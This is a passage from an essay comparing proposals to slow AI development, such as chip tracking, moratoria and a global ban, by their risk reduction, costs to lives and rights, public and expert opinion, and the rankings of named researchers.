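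Political feasibility can also reverse the ranking. Suppose governments would certainly accept chip tracking alone but had only a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to both measures, and a failed attempt at both would leave neither in place. Trying for both would then be worth 4.5 points on average, less than the 5.7 from chip tracking alone. If governments could still adopt chip tracking after a failed attempt, trying for both would again be the better choice, as long as the expected harm from tyranny was low enough.

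### What the sum leaves out

A comparison that includes only threats to civilisation leaves out ordinary deaths. At the present rate, about 180 million people would die during a three-year delay and 600 million during a ten-year one. Even safe superintelligence would not save all of them, because doctors would need time to deliver new treatments. But without the delay some would have lived much longer, and their families would have good reason to object to losing them for a small reduction in risk to future generations.

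The calculation also leaves out rights. If a government wrongly imprisoned a hundred researchers, the result for eight billion people would hardly change, but the government would have done those researchers a serious injustice. The same is true of reading private messages. If a government lawfully abolished privacy without becoming a permanent dictatorship, the calculation would not include that harm.

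The United States and China could agree on how much risk everyone else must accept, and how long they must wait for AI's benefits, without their consent. People would disagree about how long a delay should last, and an average hides that disagreement. A young, healthy person in a rich country might prefer a long delay, while someone with a fatal illness might reasonably want a much shorter one.

The five tests of invasiveness address some of these omissions. Governments could use them to rule out methods that violate basic rights before comparing the rest by their effect on risk. Some people would allow exceptions if extinction were otherwise very likely. Even then, a government should have to show that no less invasive method would work, because a very large possible benefit can make almost any measure look justified if nobody checks the alternatives.

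### Surveys, polls and the employees' letter

AI researchers disagree about how fast the field should move. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, it asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Some respondents may have changed their minds since AI began doing a large share of AI research.

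Governance experts agreed much more about what companies should do. Also in 2023, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI sent 50 proposed practices for AI companies to 92 experts, of whom 51 replied. About 98 per cent agreed with several of the practices, including assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit models. The sample was small and included employees of the leading companies. The practices are mostly forms of voluntary restraint or ordinary regulation, so the survey is weak evidence of how the experts would judge a treaty or a research ban.

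The July 2026 employees' letter is more recent, but its 1,386 signatories chose to sign it, so they are not a representative sample. People who support its call for pacing tools could also prefer different ones, such as chip tracking or embedded evaluators.

The American public is more cautious. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, but most Americans also favoured a slower pace in the other polls. People who want slower progress may still dislike a particular way of achieving it, especially if it reduces their privacy or raises their electricity bills.

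None of these results compares the methods directly. They show considerable support for caution, but not whether people would choose chip tracking over a research ban, or how much privacy they would give up for another year of delay. In a useful survey, respondents would read about each method's drawbacks and likely delay, then choose between pairs of methods.

### How people working on AI risk rank the methods

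The clearest comparisons come from individual researchers. Bostrom considers three kinds of pause and finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause until a competitor catches up. Such a pause needs no enforcement agency and ends naturally, but it may be very short because the leading companies are only a few months apart.

A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom thinks it would carry more risk of excessive bureaucracy, of AI moving into the military, and of leaders using AI to seize power. A worldwide ban could avoid some of these problems if it had no exception for national security. But it would be more likely to become permanent, and the body enforcing it might become totalitarian. He is more open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest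 data centres are idle.

Carlsmith ranks the concerns similarly but is more favourable to regulation. He thinks it is reasonable to require AI companies to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to make it illegal to proceed until a neutral outsider has certified those cases. He doesn't worry much that such rules, or a company using up its lead, would concentrate power. He worries much more about policing secret research and about one country or alliance using AI to achieve military dominance.

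Carlsmith supports serious work on international restraint despite these dangers. But he thinks the costs of restraint could eventually outweigh its benefits, even while a significant risk from AI remained. He also disagrees with people who would abandon technical safety research to campaign for a ban, since that research could help whether or not a slowdown happens.

The AI Futures Project accepts much more international control and calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". One of the plan's writers also expects a well-executed Plan A to turn out much better than harsh compute caps of the same length, but that writer is judging their own plan.

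Scher and colleagues at MIRI would accept restrictions on research to get a much longer halt. In terms of the worked example, they think the later years of delay would remove a lot of risk. Carlsmith and Plan A expect more from studying real AI systems during a shorter slowdown, so they have less reason to accept the policing of researchers.

Grace is much less worried than Bostrom about stopping for too long. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding excessive regulation, and that badly designed rules would often just slow AI by accident. Grace compares fearing a permanent halt to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out in case you can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people in the future are unlikely to forget about it.

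Bostrom describes how a pause could nevertheless keep being extended. Governments could sincerely plan to go ahead with superintelligence but decide "not yet" each time, like a swimmer putting off entering cold water, especially if the people in charge were usually healthy enough to wait another few decades. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for more than 30 years, so a long interruption is possible even for a useful technology. But other countries kept building reactors, and competition would probably also restart AI development unless one authority controlled it everywhere. Grace's confidence is therefore more convincing for a national moratorium than for a permanent world authority.

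All these rankings are provisional because researchers have examined some plans much more closely than others. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) says that nobody has publicly worked through the competing proposals as scenarios in nearly as much depth, which makes their trade-offs harder to judge and may hide contradictions. Larsen, who helped write Plan A, wants to see detailed scenarios for its rivals. Plan A's critics could write some of them, using the same assumptions about secret projects, safety progress and abuse of power, so that no plan looks better merely because its assumptions are more optimistic.
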